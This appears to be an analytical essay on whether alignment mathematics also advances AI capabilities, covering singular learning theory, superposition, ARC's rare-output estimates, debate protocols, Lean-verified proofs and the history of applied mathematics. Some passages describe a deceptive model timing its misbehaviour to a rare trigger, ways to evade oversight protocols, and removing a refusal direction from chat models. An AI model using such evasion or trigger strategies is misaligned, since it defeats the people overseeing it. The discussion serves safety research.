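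Compression is another possible use. In work presented at the Sydney programme, Edmund Lau showed that the learning coefficient controls how many bits a certain code needs to store a model's parameters. In the case with a million training examples, the main term is about 1,000 bits for the ordinary model and 200 for the singular one. A practical version for large networks would make them cheaper to run. The programme was about AI safety, but it also included a talk by Peter Bartlett on why training can go better with steps so large that the loss oscillates, which AI companies would also want to understand.

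When it launched in 2023, Timaeus wrote that fundamental progress in singular learning theory could speed up AI capabilities in the medium term, and that outreach to scientists might do so too. It told a commenter that it did not publish by default and decided project by project, but judged that its current projects posed no significant risk. It gave no figures. In 2026 some of its founders joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) to start Resolution, a larger non-profit that plans to publish openly and quickly, "subject to dual-use review".

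Resolution's founders write that singular learning theory might help people control a model's training, for example by showing when to intervene, but not choose what behaviour to aim for. They give this as a reason to combine it with other research. It is also a good reason to expect side effects, since people aiming for different behaviour can use the same methods. If the theory succeeds, both *a*, the time it saves alignment research, and *c* are likely to be large.

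### Five features in two dimensions

Singular learning theory describes a solution mostly by its geometry. Much of interpretability starts from a network's activations, the lists of numbers it computes while processing an input. A feature is a property that the network represents in its activations, such as whether a text is in French. Networks seem to represent millions of features with only thousands of numbers per layer. The leading explanation, superposition, is that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and these directions are not quite perpendicular.

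Five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72° apart. To read a feature, the network projects the activation onto that feature's direction. If only feature 1 is active, its reading is 1 and the readings for its two neighbours are cos 72°, or 0.31. A threshold of 0.5 gives the right answer for every feature. If features 1 and 2 are both active, their readings are both 1.31 and the other three are negative, so the threshold still works.

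The readout fails if features 1 and 3 are both active. Their directions are 144° apart, so each has a readout of 1 + cos 144°, or about 0.19. Feature 2 is inactive, but its direction is 72° from each of theirs, so it has a readout of 2 cos 72°, or about 0.62. Superposition therefore depends on features being sparse, meaning that few are active at once.

More dimensions help enormously, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. Compressed sensing, a theory of how to recover a signal from few measurements, explains how to read such a crowded space. Let *x* be a list of *m* feature strengths, of which at most *s* are not zero, and let the network store it as *y* = Φ*x* in *n* dimensions. The theorem requires Φ to nearly preserve length. For some δ below 1/√2,

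(1 − δ)‖*v*‖² ≤ ‖Φ*v*‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖*v*‖²

for every list *v* with at most 2*s* non-zero entries. Then *x* is the only solution of Φ*z* = *y* with the smallest total of absolute values, and a standard optimisation program can find it exactly. The condition is about 2*s* entries because the difference between two possible signals can have that many. If Φ could shrink such a difference to zero, nobody could tell the signals apart.

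A random Φ almost always satisfies this once *n* exceeds a constant times *s* log(*m*/*s*). With a million features and 100 active at once, *s* log(*m*/*s*) is about 920, so a few thousand dimensions could be enough, depending on the constant.

The theorem assumes that Φ is known, but a trained network doesn't come with a list of its feature directions. Researchers have to infer the directions and the feature strengths together, often with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few learned directions. Theorems guarantee recovery of the right directions when features are exactly sparse and occur in well-spread combinations. Real features often occur together, so an autoencoder may merge two into one. Levine lists finding out when this happens as an open problem, and solving it would let interpretability researchers know when to trust their tools.

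Understanding superposition looks less useful for capabilities. Training already finds arrangements like the pentagon without anyone designing them, so an engineer who learns about them may have little to change. Levine's proposal to train networks with less overlap is more ambiguous. He asks how small the loss can be if the directions must stay nearly perpendicular. Alignment researchers would learn from the answer how much performance is lost by making a network more readable, and other engineers would learn how much overlap is worth allowing.

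Finding a feature direction can also enable harm without making a model more capable. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that a single direction controls whether several public chat models refuse a request. Researchers can use it to predict when a model will refuse, but anyone with the model's parameters can subtract the direction and turn refusal off.

### ARC's heuristic estimates

Knowing a network's features doesn't show how often it will do something catastrophic. Suppose a network has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing a catastrophic output on each input. A million tests would have only a 0.1% chance of revealing it, but a system handling a billion requests a day would produce it about once a day. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate such probabilities from the network's parameters and structure. According to Shallow Review's *Heuristic explanations*,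 ARC's current target is a method that is certifiably at least as accurate as sampling. ARC also aims for the method to use no more computation than sampling does.

Suppose a neuron passes on positive inputs unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. If its inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, its average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average from 10,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006. In a wide network, each neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs, so its input is again nearly normal. The mean and variance of that input can be calculated from those of the previous layer, and the same calculation can be repeated for each later layer.

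The distribution is only nearly normal, so ARC's method also tracks a few higher-order corrections to make its estimates accurate. *ARC's research agenda*, a critique posted in July 2026, reports that Wu and colleagues at ARC applied the method this year to networks with random parameters and normally distributed inputs. For wide enough networks, it reached a given accuracy with substantially fewer operations than sampling. ARC has since opened a competition, with prizes of at least $100,000, to estimate the average output of such networks with eight layers of 256 neurons.

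A network with random parameters hasn't learned anything, so the result is still far from applying to a deceptive language model. ARC has also studied the probability of rare outputs in small language models. 4o4 AI's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, an automated summary, says that a method inspired by heuristic explanations beat simple sampling there, but not a search for inputs that trigger the rare output.

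The July critique calls ARC's mathematics solid but its safety case unclear. Its author, a postdoctoral mathematician, points out that Wu and colleagues also used their estimator to train a network. Differentiating the estimate shows how to adjust the parameters. The critique concludes that the result is "as much a capability advance as a safety one". That seems too strong, because training under such simple conditions doesn't show that the method can compete with ordinary training on text. But the safety and training uses are likely to advance together, because extending the estimates to trained networks and realistic data would remove the main obstacle to both.

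The critique also relies on objections by a former ARC researcher, David Matolcsi, in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. Some facts a model knows, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation. Matolcsi argues that once researchers accept this, it is unclear which other facts they may leave unexplained. A method that stops looking for explanations too early could miss a deceptive plan.

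ARC also hopes to detect outputs that look right but come from an unusual mechanism. The method would have to distinguish dangerous mechanisms from honest responses to new situations, and it would find nothing unusual in a model that had been deceptive throughout training. A strategic model could also wait to misbehave until it saw the factors of a 2,048-bit number that nobody has factorised. The probability of that input would fall far below any practical threshold, although someone might one day supply it deliberately.

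Matolcsi reports that ARC's researchers usually gave the ambitious version of the plan a 10–20% chance of success, while he put it close to zero. One ARC researcher replied in 2026 that the group now had much clearer and more falsifiable answers to most of his questions. The July critique deserves some caution because it describes ARC's results second-hand, its author had been turned down for a place to work with ARC, and the forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against AI-assisted writing. But its main objection doesn't depend on any of this. Faster estimates for random networks are useful to alignment only if ARC can solve the later steps, while someone who wants to train networks faster can ignore most of those steps.

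### Behaviour outside the training distribution

These branches are therefore poor candidates for mathematics that helps alignment without advancing capabilities, but questions within them differ a great deal in how much they would advance capabilities. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, an agenda meant for alignment research, includes questions about why some batch sizes and learning-rate schedules work better than others, and what determines how fast loss falls as models grow. Any AI company would want the answers. The agenda also includes questions about how quickly further training erases a model's safety constraints, and whether some measurable quantity could reveal a concealed goal.

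| Question | Main use in alignment | Main use in capabilities | What engineers can do without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which learning-rate schedule works best? | Predicting what training will produce | Cheaper training | Test several on small models |
| Which data builds a given circuit? | Blocking unwanted mechanisms | Building useful skills sooner | Fit data mixing laws |
| Which of two rules that fit equally well will training select? | Predicting untested behaviour | More reliable products | Test new cases and add data |
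| How fast does further training erase safety constraints? | Knowing when a model is no longer safe | Selling customisable models | Repeat the safety training |

Research on behaviour outside the training distribution favours alignment more than the branch as a whole does, but only if researchers frame the question narrowly. A general theory of how skills carry over to new situations would be extremely valuable to companies. Levine discusses a video-game agent trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent still played well but kept going right, so its skill had carried over without the intended goal. A theory of which goal an agent will learn, given that it will be skilled either way, would be more useful to alignment and add less to capabilities than the general theory.

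Companies would still pay for such a theory, since an agent that misses the coin is a bad product. But they can usually fix the agent without it, by moving the coin, watching the agent fail and training it on more examples. Alignment researchers can't do this for a failure that appears only when a system is powerful enough to resist correction. This difference is the best reason to expect *a* to exceed *c* here.

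The question is also very hard. Levine reduces the coin game to one dimension and asks how likely a network is to learn "go right". For linear policies, the simplest kind, the answer provably depends on how the game represents positions as numbers. For ordinary networks, the problem is open even with two neurons. Progress may require general tools such as the learning coefficient and χ, in which case work on this narrow question would still produce mathematics that engineers could use for other purposes.

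## Complexity theory, formal proof and AI systems that do mathematics

Complexity theory, the study of how much computing different problems require, may help people supervise an AI system when theories of training can't predict its behaviour. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so a person might be able to check the work of a far more capable AI. Alignment researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight.

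### Debate as an interactive proof

In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a claim is true. The verifier should accept true claims and almost always reject false ones, however cleverly the prover cheats. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a version called debate, in which two AI systems act as provers defending opposite answers and a person judges between them.

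Suppose the answer depends on a calculation of about a million steps. Debater A gives the final result and the result halfway through. If the final result is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and debater B picks a half that does. A then gives the result at the midpoint of that half, and B picks again. Since 2²⁰ is about a million, only one step is left after 20 rounds, and the judge checks it.

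In theory, debate works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needs an enormous amount of time. A theorem that Adi Shamir published in 1992 shows that a single prover can do the same, but only if every step of the calculation follows known rules. In alignment, some steps are human judgements, such as whether a clause in a contract is fair. Complexity theorists model these as an oracle, which answers questions without revealing how. As Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate*, the debate theorem still holds whichever oracle the calculation consults, while Shamir's does not.

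The halving method also assumes that B can find the faulty half. For example, A might claim that a 600-digit number is prime. B runs a quick test, which shows that the number has factors but doesn't reveal them. A then divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. B knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which without factorising the number, which would take far too long. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and it has come up in experiments as well as in theory.

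*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes protocols in which an honest debater with moderate computing power can always win, even against a dishonest one with unlimited computing power. But the debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, they would have to write documents justifying every part of the code.

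### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives B an easier job. A still divides the question into subclaims, but B only estimates how likely each one is to be true. A then picks a subclaim and bets that B's estimate is too high or too low. The debate continues from that subclaim until it reaches something a person can judge, and A gains whatever B loses.

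If A has hidden one falsehood among ten subclaims and neither debater can find it, B can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. A will usually pick a true one, for which B's estimate is off by only 0.1. If A repeats this in the next round, the error shrinks to about 0.01, so A gains very little by hiding the falsehood.

The main theorem assumes that an honest A knows the right answer to every subclaim in its argument and that the argument is stable. The number ρ measures this stability. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε, the conclusion changes with a probability of at most ρε. When two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of 4. A chain of 100 necessary steps has a ρ of 100, since a 0.1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

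Let *d* be the depth of the argument, meaning how many times A divides claims into smaller ones. The theorem has two parts:

- an honest A can expect a payoff of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), whatever B does;
- if A gives the right answer to a proportion *p* of the questions, some B can hold A's average payoff to *p*/ρ^(*d*+1) + η.

The second part holds even if A's arguments are unstable or obfuscated. The margin η can be arbitrarily small, but the compute B needs grows in proportion to 1/η².

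With a ρ of 4 and a depth of 2, an honest A earns at least 1/64, or about 0.0156. An A that is right 80% of the time earns at most 0.0125 + η, so η has to be below about 0.003 for honesty to earn more. Each further level of depth makes the required η four times smaller and the required computing at least 16 times larger. The bound also contains a factor of *q*2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of subclaims at each step. Going from two subclaims to ten multiplies this factor by more than 80 million. An earlier version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong, and three of the authors later found and fixed the mistake.

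### Why a reward for correct answers advances capabilities

Debate is meant to produce a reward for training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, if their assumptions hold for nearly all questions, A answers correctly with a probability above 1 − 5ε in every equilibrium of the game, where ε is a small number that measures how closely the assumptions hold. Their theorem about supervising AI therefore also applies to training it to be right on questions that people can't judge for themselves. One of the paper's examples is an AI that writes large software changes. Even a company that wasn't concerned about AI deception would want that reward, so *c* could be large if debate worked well in practice.

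The theorem may even be more useful to the company than to alignment researchers. With an ε of 0.001, A could be wrong on up to 0.5% of questions. A company can sell software with that error rate, but alignment researchers still have to worry about the errors, because they might fall on the questions where a deceptive system has most to gain.

So far, experiments have provided more evidence about the judges' accuracy than about the training. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that people and language models judge less accurately when they question a single AI adviser, which is assigned the wrong answer half the time, than when two AIs debate.

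### One prover and spot checks

Debate needs two systems of equal ability, one of which tells the truth. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, so they looked for protocols with a single prover. They started from an impossibility result by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, which rules out such protocols for arbitrary calculations that use an oracle. Suppose an answer depends on a million human judgements, and a mistake in any one of them would change it. If one judgement is false, a verifier who checks 60 at random has a 0.006% chance of finding it.

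Chen and colleagues therefore restricted themselves to robust calculations, whose results stay the same if a small proportion of the judgements change. If that proportion is 5%, a prover must falsify more than 5% of the judgements to support a false result. A verifier who checks 60 judgements at random then has at least a 95% chance of finding a falsified one, whether there are a thousand judgements or a million.

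The prover might still adapt its later answers to the earlier questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to prevent this. Because the AI is a program, the verifier can save its state, ask a question, restore the saved state and ask another, so no answer can depend on the other questions. In a test with a simple image classifier as the oracle, the verifier needed about 76 queries to check calculations that used up to 67 million. The guarantee fails if the AI can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't reset.

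These protocols could also supply rewards, so their side effect on capabilities resembles that of debate. The impossibility result is less useful to a company because it describes no way to train anything. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives another result of this kind, about a prover trying to convince a judge without revealing its evidence. It proves that a limit on such secrecy with one prover also applies to debate if the honest opponent is efficient. A regulator could learn from this what to stop asking for. But like other limits, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's result was useful to builders, since it led Chen and colleagues to a case in which oversight is possible.

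### Safeguarded AI

All these protocols leave some judgements to people. Formal verification aims for a complete proof, which requires an exact statement of what to prove. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is funding an attempt to apply it to AI. *Mathematics for Safe AI* (Dalrymple, 2023) suggested combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. The resulting programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million, according to ARIA's account of *Mathematics for Safe AI*. The programme aims to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that understands and reduces the risks of other AI agents.

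The plan has three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which outcomes are acceptable, and a proof establishes that the AI's actions lead only to acceptable outcomes in the model. Take an AI that controls the frequency of an electricity grid. Let *x* be the distance from the target frequency, in hundredths of a hertz. In a very simple world model, the controller removes a tenth of the error each second and a disturbance *w* adds at most 1 in either direction:

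new *x* = 0.9*x* + *w*, with *w* between −1 and 1.

The specification requires *x* to stay between −10 and 10. If *x* is within these limits now, 0.9*x* is between −9 and 9, so the new *x* is also between −10 and 10. Therefore, if the grid starts within its limits, it stays within them forever.

Testing could not establish this for every sequence of disturbances. But if a power station fails and *w* reaches 2, *x* can rise from 10 to 11. The proof is still correct, but it was about a model that left out failing power stations. ARIA expects that people will eventually be able to build models that humans can inspect and that comprehensively cover the physical and social conditions on which wellbeing depends. This is the most ambitious part of the plan, and a proof assistant can't check whether anyone has succeeded.

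Such a model would also be very useful for planning. An AI that can predict how a grid or an immune system will respond can look for actions that achieve its owner's aims, whatever they are. ARIA gives advancing "transformative AI" as one reason to build world models, so it doesn't treat this use as an unwanted side effect. The programme's total *c* might therefore be large even if the proofs themselves have little effect on capabilities.

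In August 2026 ARIA reorganised its portfolio and moved Mathematics for Safe AI into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to the note ARIA added to Dalrymple's document, the remit continues in full and the change affected no active funding.

### How a checked proof became a reward

Leonardo de Moura created the proof assistant Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove computer code correct (Computational Complexity blog, 2026). Mathematicians took it up partly because no one can personally verify every result they rely on. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck" and describes how Lean lets people who have never met collaborate on a proof.

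AI developers value the same certainty because they can use it to train models. They can give a model a theorem to prove, collect 16 attempts and have Lean check each one. An accepted proof gets a reward of 1 and a rejected one gets 0. If Lean accepts four, the average reward is 0.25. Training then makes the four successful attempts more likely, with a weight of 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and the other twelve less likely, with a weight of −0.25. This is reinforcement learning without human graders, and a confident tone can't affect Lean's verdict as it might a human judge's. If all 16 attempts fail, the average is 0 and the model learns nothing, so developers need problems of the right difficulty.

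Google DeepMind used Lean in this way to train AlphaProof, part of the system that reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. In a presentation, Lean FRO (2026), the non-profit that develops Lean, quotes a description of the software as the "de facto choice" for AI systems that reason about mathematics.

The reward is reliable only if the formal statement is the intended one. Levine imagines an AI tool that correctly proves a weaker inequality than the mathematician wanted. Lean would accept the proof, and training would reinforce the mistake. ARIA's specification presents the same difficulty of formalising what is meant, which is much greater for a statement like "this system is honest" than for an inequality.

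Formal libraries are also useful for training AI systems. IFP, a US think tank, has published a proposal seeking $112.5 million to formalise all of mathematics within five years. The proposal presents the project as a way to make science more rigorous and software more secure, and it includes using the library to train AI agents that produce new mathematics. A funder who paid for the library for purely protective reasons could still improve the AI systems of any company that downloaded it.

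### AI mathematics in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, in 1859. The proof was a Lean library of 17 million lines, far too long for anyone to read. A day later, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct. They had made four checks:

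1. The formal statement is the real Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people had compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. Two independent tools compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several independent checkers accepted it, two of which come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false one.

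The last check used an inert copy of the proof, in case the original files contained malicious code. This was scalable oversight of a very strong and potentially untrustworthy prover, and it worked without a second AI and without assuming that the prover was honest. But the first check depended on a statement that people had agreed on long before, and nobody has such a statement for alignment.

Understanding the proof has taken longer. Alpöge said that he was presenting the argument "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics", according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reported that he had successfully checked the Lean files and began a guide for human readers. Two days after the announcement, the guide had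 265 pages and still relied on thirteen unproved hypotheses. On 25 November a group at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of the formal proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. AI may therefore help people understand its proofs, though a shorter proof may still be unclear.

In May of the same year, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and in July Claude found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Claude also produced a 70-page paper claiming to prove Valiant's conjecture, which concerns the permanent of a matrix. The permanent is closely related to the determinant. For a two-by-two matrix, theLHS permanent is *ad* + *bc* and the determinant is *ad* − *bc*. Large determinants can be computed quickly, and the conjecture is that no comparably fast method exists for permanents. Lean accepted the formal proof,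 but NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* quotes Anthropic's warning that no human mathematician had checked it.

### Whether training AI on mathematics favours alignment

Beren made his claim about mathematical training in September, before the Riemann proof. He compares skills that a company might teach a model. He thinks coding and machine learning research help capabilities much more than alignment, while office work is roughly neutral. Mathematics, in his view, helps alignment more, because it adds mainly to the understanding that alignment needs.

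An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that alignment research needs another 20 years, 10 of them for mathematics, and that dangerous AI is 15 years away, with only one of those years depending on mathematics. Alignment research then finishes five years after dangerous AI arrives, a safety margin of −5 years. If AI does mathematics ten times as fast, alignment research needs 10 + 1 = 11 years and dangerous AI arrives after 14 + 0.1 = 14.1 years, so the margin rises to +3.1 years.

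Beren's main worry is that the mathematics of alignment may not be formalised enough for AI to help with. Models that settle famous conjectures work within highly developed fields, and he knew of no model that had invented a new field. He suspects that companies train for results that everyone can recognise. A new field would be harder to reward and perhaps harder to notice. The Riemann proof fits this pattern, since its goal was already stated in Mathlib. Beren still expects existing fields to be enough for alignment.

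Mathematicians disagree about whether AI will learn to build theories. In Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*, several predict that AI won't be good at this. Yu Deng, who won a Fields Medal in July 2026, expects people to supply new theories while AI fills in technical details. Jacob Tsimerman, who also won a Fields Medal that month, is sceptical of such limits and points out that people used to say AI would never do research mathematics.

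Levine has tried using AI for the earlier step of turning safety concerns into mathematical problems. Claude Opus 4 summarised about 100 AI safety papers for him, and in July 2026 Claude Fable wrote around 200 pages of open problems in one night. He then asked GPT-5.6 Sol to check whether each problem was still open, well posed and plausibly relevant to safety. This audit exposed the gap in Critch's proof, and the problems that passed it became the core of a public collection.

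So AI can produce precise problems quickly, but it is less clear that they are the right problems. A model can search the literature to check whether a problem is open, and a failed attempt at a proof may show that it is badly posed. There is no similar test for relevance to safety, and "plausibly relevant" is a low standard. The experiment is encouraging evidence that AI can help formalise ideas researchers already have, but it doesn't resolve Beren's worry about ideas that nobody has yet.

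### Transfer to other abilities

Beren's comparison assumes that training on mathematics mostly improves mathematics. If such training makes a model better at reasoning in general, the model will also be better at designing AI systems. In the invented example, the margin becomes negative again if this brings dangerous AI more than 3.1 years closer, and a shift of 8.1 years removes the whole gain.

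The evidence is mixed on whether gains from training a model in mathematics carry over to other subjects. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. For most of the models that did well at mathematics, the gains had not carried over. Huan and colleagues then trained copies of one model on mathematics alone, using different methods. Training on worked solutions to imitate often damaged the model's other abilities, while the gains from reinforcement learning carried over well.

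This counts against Beren's claim, because checked proofs are valuable to developers precisely as a reward for reinforcement learning. However, the experiment used ordinary problems with checkable answers, and training on Lean proofs might transfer less. The model was also small by current standards.

Ability also transfers from general training to theorem proving. De Moura (2026), in *Lean*, describes a general-purpose AI, with no special training in proving theorems, that translated a widely used compression program into Lean and proved the new version correct for every possible input. If general training already produces this skill, alignment researchers may not need companies to train models specially on mathematics. The overlap with programming can also help protect software. Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, reports that an almost fully automatic system proved over 1,200 theorems about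 existing software and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot.

A company that isn't training on mathematics will probably train on something else. If the alternative is more training on code, as Beren's ranking suggests, mathematics could be the better choice even with considerable transfer. If companies add mathematics to everything else they do, the transfer further reduces the safety margin.

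### Who directs the effort

Beren's claim is conditional on people using the models for alignment. In the invented example, if only capability researchers used them, dangerous AI would arrive after 14.1 years and alignment would still need 20, so the margin would fall from −5 to −5.9 years.

AI companies currently choose most of the mathematical problems that AI systems work on. OpenAI reportedly spent $15 million and ran 10,000 AI systems on part of another Millennium Prize Problem (Mint, *Claude solves mathematical problem that remained unsolved for 160 years*). By comparison, ARIA gives at most £500,000 to each of its small exploratory projects, which include Kosoy's theory of agents and Timaeus's work on singular learning theory. Famous conjectures bring prestige, and a company can announce success as soon as Lean verifies the proof, but few alignment problems have either advantage.

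Even pure mathematics can affect security when proofs become easy to produce. Guan and colleagues mention AI-discovered results, still under review, that would refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how hard certain problems are. Another result builds on these to attack the mathematics behind elliptic-curve encryption. If the results hold up, some methods for checking AI systems will lose their foundations, along with much else. This is one reason Guan and colleagues avoid cryptography.

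People still influence what the models work on. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse. Tsimerman has joined OpenAI's safety team and is urging other mathematicians to work on AI safety. Levine's collection lets anyone with a capable model attempt an alignment problem. But some of the year's most impressive results came from internal models that outsiders couldn't use. Researchers inside the companies may therefore get the first chance to apply such models to alignment, with as much computing as their employers allow.

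## Whether later uses of mathematics can be foreseen

Much modern encryption uses elliptic curves, which belong to number theory. G. H. Hardy, a Cambridge number theorist, considered the field one of the most harmless parts of mathematics. He wrote in *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940) that nobody had yet found a warlike purpose for number theory or relativity, and that nobody seemed likely to for many years. According to Plus Magazine, Hardy took pride in useless mathematics partly because something with no applications can't do any harm. Skovsmose, in *Hardy's deep sigh*, calls this a thesis of innocence and traces it to the claim that real mathematics has no practical value. So Hardy expected *c* to be zero only because he expected real mathematics to have no practical effects, good or bad.

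Hardy's claim was more careful than its reputation suggests. In a passage reproduced by Today in Science History, he wrote that relativity and quantum mechanics are almost as useless as number theory "at present at any rate". This is a forecast with a loose time limit, so one can ask how long it stayed true.

### Number theory and relativity after 1940

For number theory, it took about 33 years. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked for the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, showed that two people could in principle exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a secret key, but he didn't have a way to do it. In 1973 his colleague Clifford Cocks, who had trained as a number theorist, heard about the problem and quickly found a practical method. GCHQ kept the method secret until 1997, but Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found it independently in 1977, and it is now called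 RSA, after their initials.

A toy version needs two primes, say 3 and 11.

1. Multiply them to get 33, which everyone may know.
2. Multiply (3 − 1) by (11 − 1) to get 20, which stays secret.
3. Choose a public exponent that shares no factor with 20, such as 3.
4. Find a private exponent that gives a remainder of 1 when multiplied by 3 and divided by 20. The number 7 works, because 3 × 7 = 21.

To send the message 4, the sender calculates 4³ = 64 and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message. The receiver calculates 31⁷ = 27,512,614,111 and divides by 33, which leaves 4 again.

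This works because of a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. Encrypting and then decrypting raises the message *x* to the power 3 × 7 = 21. The theorem implies that if *x* shares no factor with 33, *x*²⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 33, so *x*²¹ leaves the same remainder as *x*. An eavesdropper who could split 33 into 3 and 11 could work out the private exponent, so real keys use primes with hundreds of digits.

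By 1940 there were already hints that number theory could be useful. In 1929 Lester Hill had published a cipher based on arithmetic with remainders, and in 1937 Niels Bohr and Fritz Kalckar had used a formula by Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan in their work on atomic nuclei. A well-informed contemporary might therefore have guessed that number theory would be useful for ciphers. Guessing RSA would have been much harder, because hardly anyone imagined that encryption with a public key was possible.

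Relativity mattered less to the atomic bomb than people often suppose, and physicists could probably have built the bomb without Einstein's equation. When a kilogram of uranium-235 splits completely, the products weigh about 0.9 grams less than the uranium did. By *E* = *mc*², this lost mass is equivalent to the energy of about 20,000 tons of TNT. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch made a similar calculation at the end of 1938, before Hardy's book appeared. But they could also estimate the energy without relativity, from the electrical repulsion between the two halves of the nucleus, and physicists soon measured it directly. Robert Serber, who gave the introductory lectures at Los Alamos, later pointed out that the theory of fission isn't relativistic.

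Satellite navigation depends on relativity more directly. Clocks on GPS satellites gain about 45 microseconds a day because gravity is weaker in orbit, and lose about 7 because the satellites move fast. Light travels more than 11 kilometres in the remaining 38 microseconds, so the system has to allow for the difference. The US military built GPS and uses it to guide weapons. But engineers might have managed without relativity, because they would have found the drift anyway and corrected for it. When they put a caesium clock into orbit in 1977, some people still doubted the relativistic correction, so the engineers left the correction switched off for about 20 days and measured the drift, which was within about 1% of the prediction.

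Hardy was wrong to expect that number theory would have no military use, but most of its theorems, including most of his own, still have no known military use. Someone who picked one of these theorems at random in 1940 and predicted that it would stay harmless would probably have been right.

### How long people looked for the mathematics

Other famous cases also have long delays, but the total hides something about when the time passed.

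George Boole published the mature form of his algebra of true and false statements in 1854. In 1937 Claude Shannon, a master's student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), showed that the same algebra describes electrical switches. Write *xy* for two switches in series, which pass current only if both are closed, and *x* + *y* for two in parallel, which pass it if either is. Then

*xy* + *xz* = *x*(*y* + *z*),

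so an engineer can replace a circuit that has four contacts with one that has three. Shannon had met Boole's algebra in a philosophy course, and he worked with relay circuits at MIT. Someone had in fact guessed the connection much earlier. The philosopher Charles Peirce suggested in a letter of 1886 that electrical switches could carry out logic, but little came of it for fifty years.

Medical scanning is a stranger case, because the mathematics it needed was published decades earlier but probably made no difference to when scanners arrived. In 1917 Johann Radon proved that anyone who knows the total of some quantity along every straight line through a region can recover the quantity at each point. An X-ray scanner measures such totals, since each beam shows how much the tissue along its path absorbs. Allan Cormack took up the problem in 1956 after working at a hospital in Cape Town. He solved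 it himself and learned of Radon's paper only years later. Godfrey Hounsfield, working separately at the British company EMI, built the machine that produced the first scan of a patient's brain in 1971.

Einstein, by contrast, used existing mathematics and had help finding it. Bernhard Riemann introduced his geometry of curved spaces in 1854. In 1912 Einstein asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, to help him express his ideas about gravity. Einstein published general relativity in 1915.

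| Mathematics | Use | Delay in years | When someone took up the problem | Years from then to the use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euler's theorem, 1763 | Public-key encryption, 1973 | 210 | 1970, Ellis | 3 |
| Boole's algebra, 1854 | Switching circuits, 1937 | 83 | 1936, Shannon | 1 |
| Riemann's geometry, 1854 | General relativity, 1915 | 61 | 1912, Einstein and Grossmann | 3 |
| Radon's theorem, 1917 | Medical scanning, 1971 | 54 | 1956, Cormack | 15 |

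Most of the delay came before the people in the fourth column took up the problem. Once they did, the mathematics was in use within a few years, or within fifteen years when the inventor also had to wait for a machine. But the dates in that column are a matter of judgement, since telephone engineers had been designing relay circuits for decades before Shannon, and Einstein had been thinking about gravity since 1907. Such tables also leave out people who look for mathematics and never find it.

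### Rowlett's seven stories

The account of Riemann and Einstein appears in Peter Rowlett's *The unplanned impact of mathematics* (*Nature*, 2011). British and American research funders had been asking applicants to predict the impact of their work, which Rowlett thought extremely problematic. He asked members of the British Society for the History of Mathematics for little-known stories of mathematics that turned out to be useful. He printed seven and concluded that nobody can guarantee in advance which pure mathematics will find an application.

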